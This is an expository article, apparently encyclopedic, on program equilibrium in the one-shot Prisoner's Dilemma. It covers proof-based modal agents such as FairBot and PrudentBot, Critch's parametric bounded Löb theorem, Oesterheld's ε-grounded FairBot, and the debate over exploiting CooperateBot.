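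For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, a large enough K leads to mutual defection with WaitFairBot. WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot up to world K, so the agent must respond to both in the same way. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defection by then and defects at world K. WaitFairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate at world K, so it defects too. The paper states this result without proof. According to MIRI, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found at a workshop in September 2013 that the result was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected, and LaVictoire removed the proof when it looked likely to dominate the section.

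Barasz and colleagues nevertheless consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one is likely to meet. Some agents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore their opponents' behavior, and others, such as FairBot, respond to it sensibly. Nobody trying to win a Prisoner's Dilemma would submit TrollBot. Barasz and colleagues make this judgment informally and leave open whether it can be made precise. It is also more convincing for TrollBot and JustBot than for WaitFairBot, since a designer with no interest in spiting anyone might still write a program whose decisions can be predicted only with a stronger proof system.

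A reply to LaVictoire's forum announcement gives a somewhat reassuring example of that last case. It describes a more sophisticated FairBot that searches alternately for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that it defects, using stronger and stronger systems. Predicting this program generally requires a very strong system. But the program acts as soon as it finds a proof, and against PrudentBot it finds one early, so the two cooperate. A complicated program can therefore cooperate with a simpler one if its response to that particular opponent is easy to prove.

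LaVictoire compares matches between modal agents to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which illustrated the value of tough but fair strategies. He sees modal agents as a similarly simple setting for studying superrationality, with levels of deduction replacing a history of moves.

### The assumptions behind the results

LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their theorems mean that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They present the theorems as evidence that a better decision theory is possible, but don't claim that it is practical. Governments and companies may resemble the agents in the paper more than individual people do, but LaVictoire and colleagues don't consider applying the theorems to such organizations straightforward either. The results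 depend on seven assumptions.

1. The exchange of source code is perfect. Each program receives the exact text that its opponent will run, and neither player can hide or fake anything.
2. Proof search has no limit. The agents act on whether a proof exists at all, however long it is, which no real program can determine in general. The 2014 paper asserted that all of its theorems would also hold for programs with length limits, given the right parameters. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note that such bounded versions "have yet to be proved".
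3. The proof system is sound. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable only if what they prove about their opponents is true.
4. The agents are deterministic. They either cooperate or defect, without randomizing, and they know their opponent's algorithm for certain instead of assigning probabilities to several possible ones.
5. There are two players. Barasz and colleagues find it much harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.
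6. There is one game, and everybody knows which action is the good one. FairBot's designer has to specify in advance that the program should look for proofs of cooperation. In games with several good outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot still have to settle on one of them, and the theory does not explain how.
7. Agents respond to behavior alone. A modal agent ignores how its opponent's code is written, which lets it cooperate with strangers but prevents it from telling JustBot from FairBot.

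## Proof search with a length limit, 2016–2019

### The missing proof

FairBot as defined in 2014 cannot be run as a program, because no finite search can rule out proofs of every length. Against DefectBot, its search would never end. Barasz and colleagues knew this and called their use of formulas in place of programs a "bait-and-switch". They defended it by saying that logicians were familiar with versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. They described one program with such a limit, FiniteFairBot, which searches all proofs up to length N. They said two copies would cooperate if N was large enough, but did not work out the proof.

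MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) reports that some readers objected to the infinitary methods and worried that not all of the results would carry over to finite computations. Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at MIRI, also had doubts. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls that several people expected length-limited agents to cooperate in the same way, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He adds that people sometimes leave a result unwritten because it is hard to write up, and that the difficulty sometimes arises because the result is false.

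*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version of the paper in 2019. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied how long proofs of certain consistency statements have to be. Critch says that citing Pudlák would almost have been enough, but the agents' own code often refers to the length of the proofs that others write about them.

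### A search that always ends

The length-limited program, FairBotₖ, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives Python code for it under a new name, DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". This version generates every string of up to k characters and runs a proof checker on each one. There are finitely many such strings, so the program always halts.

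FairBotₖ is unexploitable for the same reason as the original FairBot, but the length limit can make it defect against a program that cooperates. If k is 5, no proof fits within the limit, so FairBotₖ defects even against CooperateBot. Once k is large enough for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, FairBotₖ cooperates with it.

When k is very large, FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider this case without hints, himself included, got the outcome wrong at first. His evidence is anecdotal, but the mistake is easy to understand. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has a line of code that tells it to go first, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit, find nothing and defect.

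Proof length is another reason to expect defection. The most direct way to prove what a program does is to trace its run step by step. FairBotₖ's run may include checking every string of up to k characters, and a full record of that would be vastly longer than k, so it could not fit within the opponent's limit.

The programs cooperate for all sufficiently large k, because a proof of cooperation then fits into k characters. The proof uses a general argument about the code, like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem, instead of tracing the search.

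### How long is a proof?

Critch measures the length of a proof in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any computer to store. For a proof system S, □[n] P means that S proves P in n or fewer characters. Critch writes the limit as a subscript. Like the unlimited □P, □[n] P is a sentence of arithmetic.

The system S can be any first-order system that can represent computable functions, allows abbreviations, and can write a number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. Peano Arithmetic qualifies if one adds abbreviations and binary notation. Traditional Peano Arithmetic writes 5 as SSSSS0, the fifth successor of zero, while binary notation writes it as 101. Abbreviations let a proof use a long number many times while writing it in full only once.

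The proof of Löb's theorem relied on three facts about □, and each now has a cost in characters.

- Joining two proofs is cheap. If S proves A → B in a characters and A in b characters, it proves B in a + b characters plus a constant.
- Filling in a number is cheap as well. If S has a proof that φ(k) holds for all k, it can prove φ(k) for any particular k by adding a number of characters roughly proportional to lg k.
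- Verifying a proof may be expensive. If S proves P in n characters, it can also prove □[n] P, but it has to encode the original proof as a number and check it line by line.

Critch writes the length of this verifying proof as E(n), where E is the expansion function. S must also prove the corresponding statement about itself, □[n] P → □[E(n)] □[n] P. How fast E grows depends largely on the Gödel numbering. An inefficient numbering turns a short proof into an enormous number, which the verifying proof must contain.

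### Why the limit has to be a variable

FairBot's length limit k is part of its code, so the sentence to prove, "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", changes with k. If the proof turns out to be longer than k characters, raising k produces a different sentence about a different program, which needs its own proof. This problem kept Critch from using Pudlák's results directly, and it also arises when trying to apply a version of Löb's theorem for a single fixed limit, such as a million characters, to FairBot.

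Critch solves this by treating k as a variable and proving the result for all large k at once. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular program in S only requires substituting the value of k, which takes 30 binary digits for a limit of a billion. The space available grows with k, while the space needed to write k grows only with lg k. The method would fail in the traditional notation, where writing k alone takes more than k characters.

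### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that

**if S ⊢ ∀k (□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)), then S ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).**

Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then S proves p(k) itself for every k above the threshold.

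"Fast enough" means that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of E(c·lg k). For FairBotₖ, f(k) is simply k. If verifying a proof squares its length, so that E(n) = n², the condition holds because k outgrows any multiple of (lg k)². If E(n) were 2ⁿ, then E(c·lg k) would be kᶜ, and k would not outgrow it. The theorem therefore applies to FairBotₖ only if E grows more slowly than every exponential function, which is why an efficient Gödel numbering matters.

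The proof needs a self-referring sentence for each k, and they all have to come from one formula. Critch obtains them from a parametric version of the diagonal lemma. For any property G that involves a formula and a number, there is a formula ψ such that S proves, for all k,

ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the Gödel number of ψ. The construction resembles a quine. Let e be the function that takes the Gödel number of a formula θ with two variables and returns the Gödel number of the formula obtained by putting θ's own number in the first place. Now let θ(n, k) be the formula G(e(n), k), and let ψ(k) be θ(⌜θ⌝, k). Then ψ(k) says that G holds of e(⌜θ⌝) and k, and e(⌜θ⌝) is the Gödel number of ψ itself.

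### The proof, line by line

Choose a function g that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). With E(n) = n² and f(k) = k, for example, g(k) = (lg k)² will do, since E(g(k)) is then (lg k)⁴. By the parametric diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ for which S proves, for all k,

ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)).

This is the sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem, with a length limit on its box. Assume that S proves □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for all k. Then S proves each of the following lines. The term c·lg k covers bookkeeping, and the constant c may change from line to line.

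1. ψ(k) → (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □[c·lg k] (ψ(k) → (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k))). Line 1 has one proof for all k, so S only has to fill in the number.
3. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[g(k) + c·lg k] (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)). This joins a proof of ψ(k) to the proof in line 2.
4. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[E(g(k))] □[g(k)] ψ(k), because S can verify a proof at the cost given by E.
5. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[g(k) + E(g(k)) + c·lg k] p(k), by joining the proofs in lines 3 and 4.
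6. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[f(k)] p(k), for all k above some number k₁, because f(k) eventually exceeds the total length in line 5.
7. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), for all k above k₁, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. ψ(k), for all k above k₁, because line 7 is exactly what ψ(k) is equivalent to.
9. □[g(k)] ψ(k), for all k above some larger number k̂. Line 8 also has one proof for all k, so each ψ(k) has a proof of about c·lg k characters, and g(k) eventually exceeds that.
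10. p(k), for all k above k̂, from lines 7 and 9.

The logic is the same as in the unlimited theorem, but g must now be small enough that the proof of p(k) in line 6, including the characters S uses for verification, fits within f(k) characters, and large enough that the proof of ψ(k) in line 9 fits within g(k). The growth condition on f ensures that some g meets both requirements. S must also be able to prove the inequality behind line 6, which is easy when f and E are simple functions.

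Patrick Stevens objected to the fourth version of the preprint in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016). He allowed that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but worried that k̂ might be a "non-standard" number, larger than every ordinary number. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic have unintended models that contain such numbers, and no first-order axioms can exclude these models. If k̂ were non-standard, FairBotₖ would cooperate with itself only for values of k that no real program could have.

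The objection seems to misplace the threshold. In Critch's statement, "there is a k̂" stands outside the ⊢ sign, so k̂ is an ordinary number, and S proves p(k) for every k above it. If S proved only that some threshold exists, that threshold could be non-standard in some models. FairBotₖ also searches through ordinary finite strings, not for proofs inside a model. One could reinterpret the whole theorem, including the words outside the ⊢ sign, in a non-standard model, but one could do the same to any theorem that says a number with some property exists.

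### Two FairBots with the same limit

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". S can read off from the code that if there is a proof of p(k) with at most k characters, the search will find one and FairBotₖ will cooperate. So S proves

∀k (□[k] p(k) → p(k)),

which is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k. If E grows slowly enough, S therefore proves p(k) for all k above k̂, and the two programs really do cooperate. Since FairBotₖ cooperates only after finding a proof, it also follows that a proof of at most k characters exists.

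For such a k, two copies of FairBotₖ form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two unlimited FairBots do. (Critch uses the same payoffs as Howard, with 2 each for mutual cooperation.) Earlier copy-checking programs were computable but fragile. Critch wanted computable programs that were also robust, as the uncomputable modal agents were, and for that he needed more than a result about identical copies.

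### G-fair agents

Suppose FairBotₘ plays FairBotₙ, where m is a million and n is a number with ten million binary digits that follow no pattern. FairBotₘ needs a proof about a program whose code contains n. Writing n down takes ten million characters, and FairBotₘ checks only proofs of up to a million characters, so it defects. FairBotₙ can check much longer proofs, but it can't find a proof that FairBotₘ cooperates, because FairBotₘ doesn't. For any m, both defect if n is large enough.

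Critch's remedy is to let the search limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let G be a nonnegative increasing function. An agent Aₖ with parameter k is *G-fair* if, for any opponent Opp, S proves

□[k + G(length of Opp)] (Opp(Aₖ) = C) → Aₖ(Opp) = C.

In words, if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with Aₖ, and the proof is no longer than k plus an allowance for the opponent's length, then Aₖ cooperates. The robust cooperation theorem is then the following:

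**If E grows slowly enough and G grows fast enough, then for any G-fair agents Aₖ and Bₖ, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all sufficiently large m and n.**

The agents can have different limits, m and n, and different code. The proof each agent needs must contain both m and n, and its length, including verification, is on the order of E(c·(lg m + lg n)). The number m in Aₘ's limit covers the part that depends on lg m. The code of Bₙ contains n, so it is at least about lg n characters long. The allowance therefore covers the part that depends on lg n, provided G outgrows E. The same holds for Bₙ with the roles reversed. Each agent can then find the proof about the other, by the circular argument that made two unlimited FairBots cooperate.

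Fairness requires an agent to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair. The theorem therefore does not by itself protect agents from exploitation. FairBot has that protection because it cooperates *only* when it has found a proof, a restriction that fairness does not impose.

A G-fair agent must treat a proof of the opponent's cooperation as sufficient reason to cooperate. The theorem doesn't cover PrudentBot, which also requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not know whether existing results in logic were enough to produce length-limited versions of all the modal agents.

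The theorem gives a threshold for each pair of designs, not a single threshold that works for every opponent. So someone who submits Aₘ without knowing the opponent's design can't tell from the theorem whether m is large enough.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. In the preprint, Critch argues that neither classical game theory nor causal decision theory adequately describes programs that reason about their own and each other's source code. One might object that causal reasoning handles this case well. The opponent reads a program's code, predicts that the program will cooperate, and cooperates in return, all through ordinary cause and effect.

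Critch answers that the program benefits because its opponent predicts its behavior from its source code. The program outputs its decision to cooperate after this prediction, so the output can't cause the benefit. A program that chose its output for its causal consequences would treat the opponent's move as fixed and defect. FairBot would then have no sound proof that the program cooperates, so it would defect too. The situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the opponent's proof search in place of the predictor.

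A defender of causal decision theory can still reasonably reply that the person who writes the program acts before anyone reads it, and that submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot causes a FairBot opponent to cooperate. Program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the programs, so they can choose FairBot on causal grounds. Critch's argument works only for an agent that decides while it is running, when the opponent already has its code. FairBot only follows a rule, and the two sides disagree about whether its output counts as a decision.

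In 2022, Critch and colleagues made a different argument against classical game theory. Designers can be in equilibrium only if they know how their programs will interact. If even experts cannot predict the outcome of one match between two short programs, it makes little sense to model designers as if they had already found their best replies. This argument doesn't depend on any view about causation, and Critch's experience with his FairBot question gives it some support.

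The journal article, Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), puts less weight on decision theory than the preprint. It presents the same two results, but its abstract uses formal verification software and theorem provers as examples of bounded reasoning. The abstract also states that the agents are unexploitable, which the preprint mentioned only in its main text. The bibliography no longer includes Gibbard and Harper on causal decision theory, Nozick on Newcomb's problem, or Thomas Schelling, whose study of nuclear deterrence through simple games served as a model in the preprint. It adds a textbook on provability logic, the manual of a computer language for proofs, and an earlier paper by Pudlák. These changes suit a logic journal and suggest that Critch cut or shortened the argument about causation.

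Logicians who study self-reference often treat Löb's theorem as an obstacle. If an agent's logic contains both Löb's theorem and the rule that whatever the agent can prove is true, the agent can prove anything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch as embracing the theorem, since he keeps it and gives up the rule. The paper develops logics that avoid the obstacle another way, but leaves open whether agents using them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

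### What a search costs

The theorem guarantees that a threshold k̂ exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on the proof system, the encoding and the sentence p. Some invented numbers show how it could be large. Suppose that verification squares the length of a proof and that each piece of bookkeeping takes 1,000·lg k characters. Then g(k) has to be at least 1,000·lg k, and the proof of p(k) needs about (1,000·lg k)² characters. The limit k exceeds that length only when k is above about 900 million. A better proof system would lower the threshold, but the constants would have to be worked out before anyone could choose k with confidence. If k is too small, both FairBots defect and get 1 each.

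Searching through all strings is impractical even at short lengths. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are 64ᵏ strings of length k. A computer that checked a trillion strings per second would need about three million times the age of the universe to check all those of length 20. Even simple facts can have long formal proofs. To be safe, Critch and colleagues allow a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, for a proof that DefectBot defects, although they think a hardworking undergraduate could write one out by hand.

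Successful and unsuccessful searches also differ in running time. A program that tries short strings first can stop at the first proof, so its running time depends on the length of that proof and not on k. If it finds no proof, it has to try every string up to the limit. FairBotₖ would therefore take longest against DefectBot, even though DefectBot's behavior is the easiest to predict. It could shorten such matches by also searching for proofs that the opponent defects.

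Real theorem provers use heuristics rather than trying every string, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to apply to these provers too. But G-fairness requires S to prove that if a short enough proof exists, the agent cooperates, and a heuristic search that might overlook a proof does not guarantee this. The designer would have to show that the search reliably finds the proofs the argument depends on.

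## Simulation with a small chance of stopping, 2018–2019

### Opaque opponents

A program that searches for proofs needs an opponent it can prove things about. FairBot's rule is only a few lines long, and a proof system can reason about it in general terms. A large neural network is also a program, but its behavior depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and there may be no practical way to prove what it will do. Cooper and colleagues count this as a practical difficulty with the proof-based approach. Even if the network always cooperated, a FairBot that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length would probably find no proof of this and defect. But anyone who has the network can run it and see what it does.

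Caspar Oesterheld, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, shares this doubt. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan about program equilibrium, he asks which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan suggests that the proofs represent well-founded beliefs about the other player, and Oesterheld says he also reads the work in this more metaphorical way. But the metaphor only helps if something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof, and Filan grants that it may not.

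### The ε-grounded FairBot

Simulation avoids the problem of opacity, but two programs that simply run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line. (The paper appeared online in 2018 and in the 2019 volume of the journal *Theory and Decision*.) His program is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.05:

```
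ε-grounded FairBot, playing against program X:
    with probability ε:  cooperate
    otherwise:           run X against this program
                         and copy X's action
```

The program defects only by copying an opponent that defects against it. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating with probability ε corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's simulated move corresponds to the previous move.

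One run of X is enough even if X randomizes. If X cooperates with probability 0.7, a program that runs X once and copies the result also cooperates with probability 0.7. The program doesn't need to analyze X's code.

### Why two of them halt

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which likewise either cooperates immediately or runs Row's program, and so on. The chain reaches n nested runs only if none of the first n random draws stops it, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 0.6 percent for n = 100. This probability goes to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

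The mean number of nested runs is the sum of these probabilities:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.05, the mean is 19 nested runs. Column's program starts its own chain, so a match takes 38 on average.

Every chain of simulations ends with a program that cooperates without running anything. The program that ran it copies this action, as does each earlier program in the chain. So the two players' programs cooperate with probability 1, although each has only a small chance of cooperating immediately.

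The players don't have to use the same ε. As Oesterheld states the result in his 2022 note, only one of the two values has to be above 0. If Row uses 0.05 and Column uses 0, Column's program is the naive simulator that never halts against its own copy. It does halt against Row's program, which eventually stops the chain. Because only every other program in the chain can stop it, Row's chain averages 38 nested runs, compared with 19 when both players use 0.05.

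### When cooperation is the best response

Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits any program at all. Let p be the probability that Row's program cooperates when it receives Column's source code. When Column's program runs Row's, it supplies exactly the input that Row's program gets in the real match. Row's program therefore can't plan to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match. It cooperates with probability p in both, and Column's program cooperates with probability

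q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

With the payoffs used here, Column's cooperation is always worth 3 to Row, and Row's own cooperation always costs Row 1. Row's expected payoff is therefore 1 + 3q − p, which works out as

1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is less than 2/3, this rises with p, so Row does best to always cooperate and get 3. If ε is 2/3, Row gets 3 whatever it does, so cooperating is still a best response. If ε is greater than 2/3, Row does best to defect, because Column's program cooperates so often without running Row's. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3. With ε = 0.05, for example, Row gets 3 if it cooperates and 1.15 if it defects.

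The limit of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. In Howard's version of the game, the other player's cooperation is worth only 2, and the same calculation gives a limit of 1/2.

If the rules treat running forever as defection, Row gains nothing by submitting a program that does so. Column's program would usually run forever too and also count as defecting, so Row would get 1 + 3ε, the same as with DefectBot. The argument assumes that programs receive only source code and random numbers. A program that could also read a clock, or count how many copies of itself were running, might cooperate in simulations and defect in the match.

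The equilibrium also depends on how ε enters the rule. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a similar program called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. Instead of simulating the opponent, NicerBot uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The post objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation from NicerBot and earns 3 + ε, or 3.05 when ε = 0.05. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the same opponent earns only about 2.91, because FairBot cooperates less when its opponent cooperates less.

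### A choice between safety and speed

Unlike the original FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, which gives DefectBot an expected payoff of 1 + 3ε and leaves the ε-grounded FairBot with 1 − ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer.

| ε | DefectBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | Mean nested runs per chain against a copy |
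|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1.003 | 0.999 | 999 |

Halving ε halves the loss and roughly doubles the computation. Another forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, finds simulation more intuitive than proof but lists long running times among this program's weaknesses. The ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot at most once and takes longest against programs like itself, whereas a length-limited FairBot takes longest against DefectBot.

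Filan finds these long chains wasteful. Two proof-based programs need only the time it takes to find one proof, while two simulators keep running each other without producing new information. Oesterheld largely agrees, but points out that the program doesn't have to carry out every run. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can execute, already look for certain kinds of shortcuts. A compiler could detect that the chain will end in cooperation and that every program above will copy it, and return "cooperate" immediately.

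Such a shortcut requires the compiler to recognize the opponent's code. Copy-checking programs had the same weakness, but here failing to recognize the code only slows the program down. If an added space confuses the compiler, the program can still run the full chain and cooperate.

### Other rules, other games

Copying the opponent is only one possible reaction. Oesterheld generalizes the program to other two-player games by letting the designer choose a rule π. The rule specifies an opening move, π(∅), and a reply π(a) to each move a that the opponent might make. Either can be random. The resulting program is the ε-grounded πBot:

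```
ε-grounded πBot, playing against program X:
    with probability ε:  play π(∅)
    otherwise:           run X against this program,
                         call X's action a, and play π(a)
```

The ε-grounded FairBot is the case where π(∅) is cooperation and π(a) is simply a.

Oesterheld suggests in the interview that, in games with degrees of cooperation, π could be slightly more generous than the opponent's last move, so that the players work up to a good outcome. Suppose each player can put between $0 and $10 into a joint project, and π starts with $2 and then gives $1 more than the opponent gave, up to the maximum. When two such programs meet, the innermost one gives $2, the one that ran it gives $3, and so on, so a program needs at least eight nested runs below it to reach $10. This happens about two-thirds of the time with ε = 0.05, but only about one-sixth of the time with ε =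 0.2. A rule that builds up cooperation slowly therefore needs a small ε.

Other rules might respond to an uncooperative opponent by punishing it, or by making a move that is safe whatever it does. Filan proposes both but is unsure whether both lead to equilibria. Oesterheld expects punishment to be enough to determine which equilibria are possible, but thinks a player who wants to do well against unfamiliar opponents might sometimes prefer the generous approach.

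### The correspondence with a repeated game

The comparison with tit for tat can be made exact. Cooper and colleagues describe a chain of πBots as a simulation of a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the game lasts 20 rounds on average. The innermost program plays the first round, because it has no earlier move to react to, and each program above it plays one round later.

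The payoffs also match, in that each player's expected payoff in the program game equals their expected total in the repeated game divided by the expected number of rounds. Whenever a πBot runs its opponent, the opponent receives the same input and so acts with the same probabilities. It therefore behaves like a player in the repeated game who uses those probabilities in every round, regardless of earlier moves. Against such a player, π makes its opening move in the first round and reacts to the previous move in every later round. The first round makes up a share ε of the expected number of rounds (1 in 20 when ε = 0.05), and ε is also the probability that the πBot acts without running its opponent.

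For example, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With ε = 0.05 there are 19 later rounds on average, so the expected total is 23, or 1.15 per round. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 19, or 0.95 per round. The per-round figures are the payoffs of DefectBot and the ε-grounded FairBot in the table above.

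Exploitability also carries over. One measure of it is how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. This is 0.2 per round for tit for tat with ε = 0.05, and also 0.2 for the ε-grounded FairBot. In the interview, Oesterheld says that a strategy and its πBot are equally exploitable. The πBot at least can't be more exploitable, because every program that plays against it corresponds to a way of playing the repeated game against π. Someone with a safe strategy for the repeated game can therefore turn it into a safe program, provided the strategy reacts only to the opponent's last move.

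Two πBots may still do worse together than their strategies would in the repeated game. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two restaurants. In the repeated game, both start at the first restaurant, and each then goes to the one the other didn't choose last time. They alternate between the restaurants and always meet. In the program game, each program's choice depends on whether its own chain has an even or odd number of nested runs. The two chains are independent, so the programs choose the same restaurant only about half the time. Two ε-grounded FairBots avoid this problem because their strategies cooperate in every round of the repeated game, whichever round each program's chain reaches.

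### Only one past move

A πBot can react only to the opponent's last move, which rules out some of the best-known strategies for repeated games, including two that Filan mentions. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves.

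To compute its own last move, a program would have to run itself as well as its opponent. If both programs do this with ε = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs nearly doubles at each level and the computation may never end. The same happens when a program has more than one opponent to simulate. Setting ε to 1/2 or more would stop the growth, but the program would then make at least half its decisions without any information about its opponent.

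Oesterheld wonders how much πBots can do beyond variations on tit for tat. Cooper and colleagues add that even in two-player games, πBots can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Like the original FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues call defection the obviously correct response to CooperateBot and quote Binmore's view that rational players should be able to exploit bad play.

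Many readers feel that it is wrong to take advantage of a trusting partner. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could also "choose" to mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and staying home counts as defecting. Nobody would infect their friends to thank the virus for not mutating. Barasz and colleagues conclude that people object to exploiting CooperateBot because they imagine it as a person.

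Oesterheld's reply, in the interview with Filan, is that CooperateBot may be part of a strategy. Suppose Column flips a coin to decide between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that we can call Tester. Tester runs Row's program against CooperateBot and cooperates only if Row's program cooperates there. Row has four options:

| Row's program | Against CooperateBot | Against Tester | Average |
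|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates with CooperateBot only | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperates with Tester only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Defects against both | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Row loses one point on average by exploiting CooperateBot, whatever it does against Tester. But Row can now exploit Tester, because Column has no program that checks how Row treats Tester. Column can add one, then another that checks how Row treats that program, and so on. CooperateBot is at the bottom of this hierarchy, and each program above it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program one level down.

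Suppose Column is 1 − ε times as likely to pick each level as the level below it. Cooperating with the program at a given level lowers Row's payoff by 1 if Column picks that level and raises it by 3 if Column picks the next level up. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, or equivalently if ε is at most 2/3. The same condition applies to the ε-grounded FairBot, because Column's random choice of a level plays the same role as the random draws that end a chain of simulations.

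Filan objects that the world contains far more objects than agents. A water bottle also does the same thing whatever anyone does to it, and people shouldn't treat it as a partner. Contestants in real tournaments also submit naive programs. Oesterheld accepts much of this. He says one should mostly try to exploit such programs in a tournament, because he guesses that perhaps 30 percent of entries fundamentally don't work and very few are sophisticated tests. He would be more careful if he knew that the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium.

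Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 when the opponent really is CooperateBot and loses 3 when it is Tester. A program should therefore cooperate with CooperateBot only if it is at least a third as likely to meet Tester as to meet CooperateBot. That is plausible against an expert who knows the literature, but not in most tournaments, and certainly not with a cold virus. The two sides mostly have different opponents in mind. CooperateBot's source code is the same in every case, so the programmer has to estimate these chances from other information.

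Oesterheld also thinks it is difficult to exploit CooperateBot well. The program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game, tit for tat could defect once in round 20 to find out, but a program in a one-shot game cannot. It could defect against any opponent that never reads its source code, but Oesterheld considers this a trick rather than a solution. An opponent could also get around this check by reading the code and ignoring it.

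PrudentBot instead checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, but this test doesn't transfer easily to simulation. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot, before copying its opponent, first runs it once against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. A copy of this program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the test sometimes mistakes a copy for CooperateBot. One such mistake anywhere in a chain is enough to make the program at the top defect. The probability c that the program cooperates with a copy satisfies

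c = ε + (1 − ε)²c,

so c = 1/(2 − ε). However small ε is, the two programs cooperate only about half the time.

The program can mostly fix this by running the test three times and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with a copy of itself 99.8 percent of the time and still exploits CooperateBot. But against Column's hierarchy with the same ε, it averages only about 2.1, while the ordinary ε-grounded FairBot gets 3.

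## Whether proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate, 2022–2023

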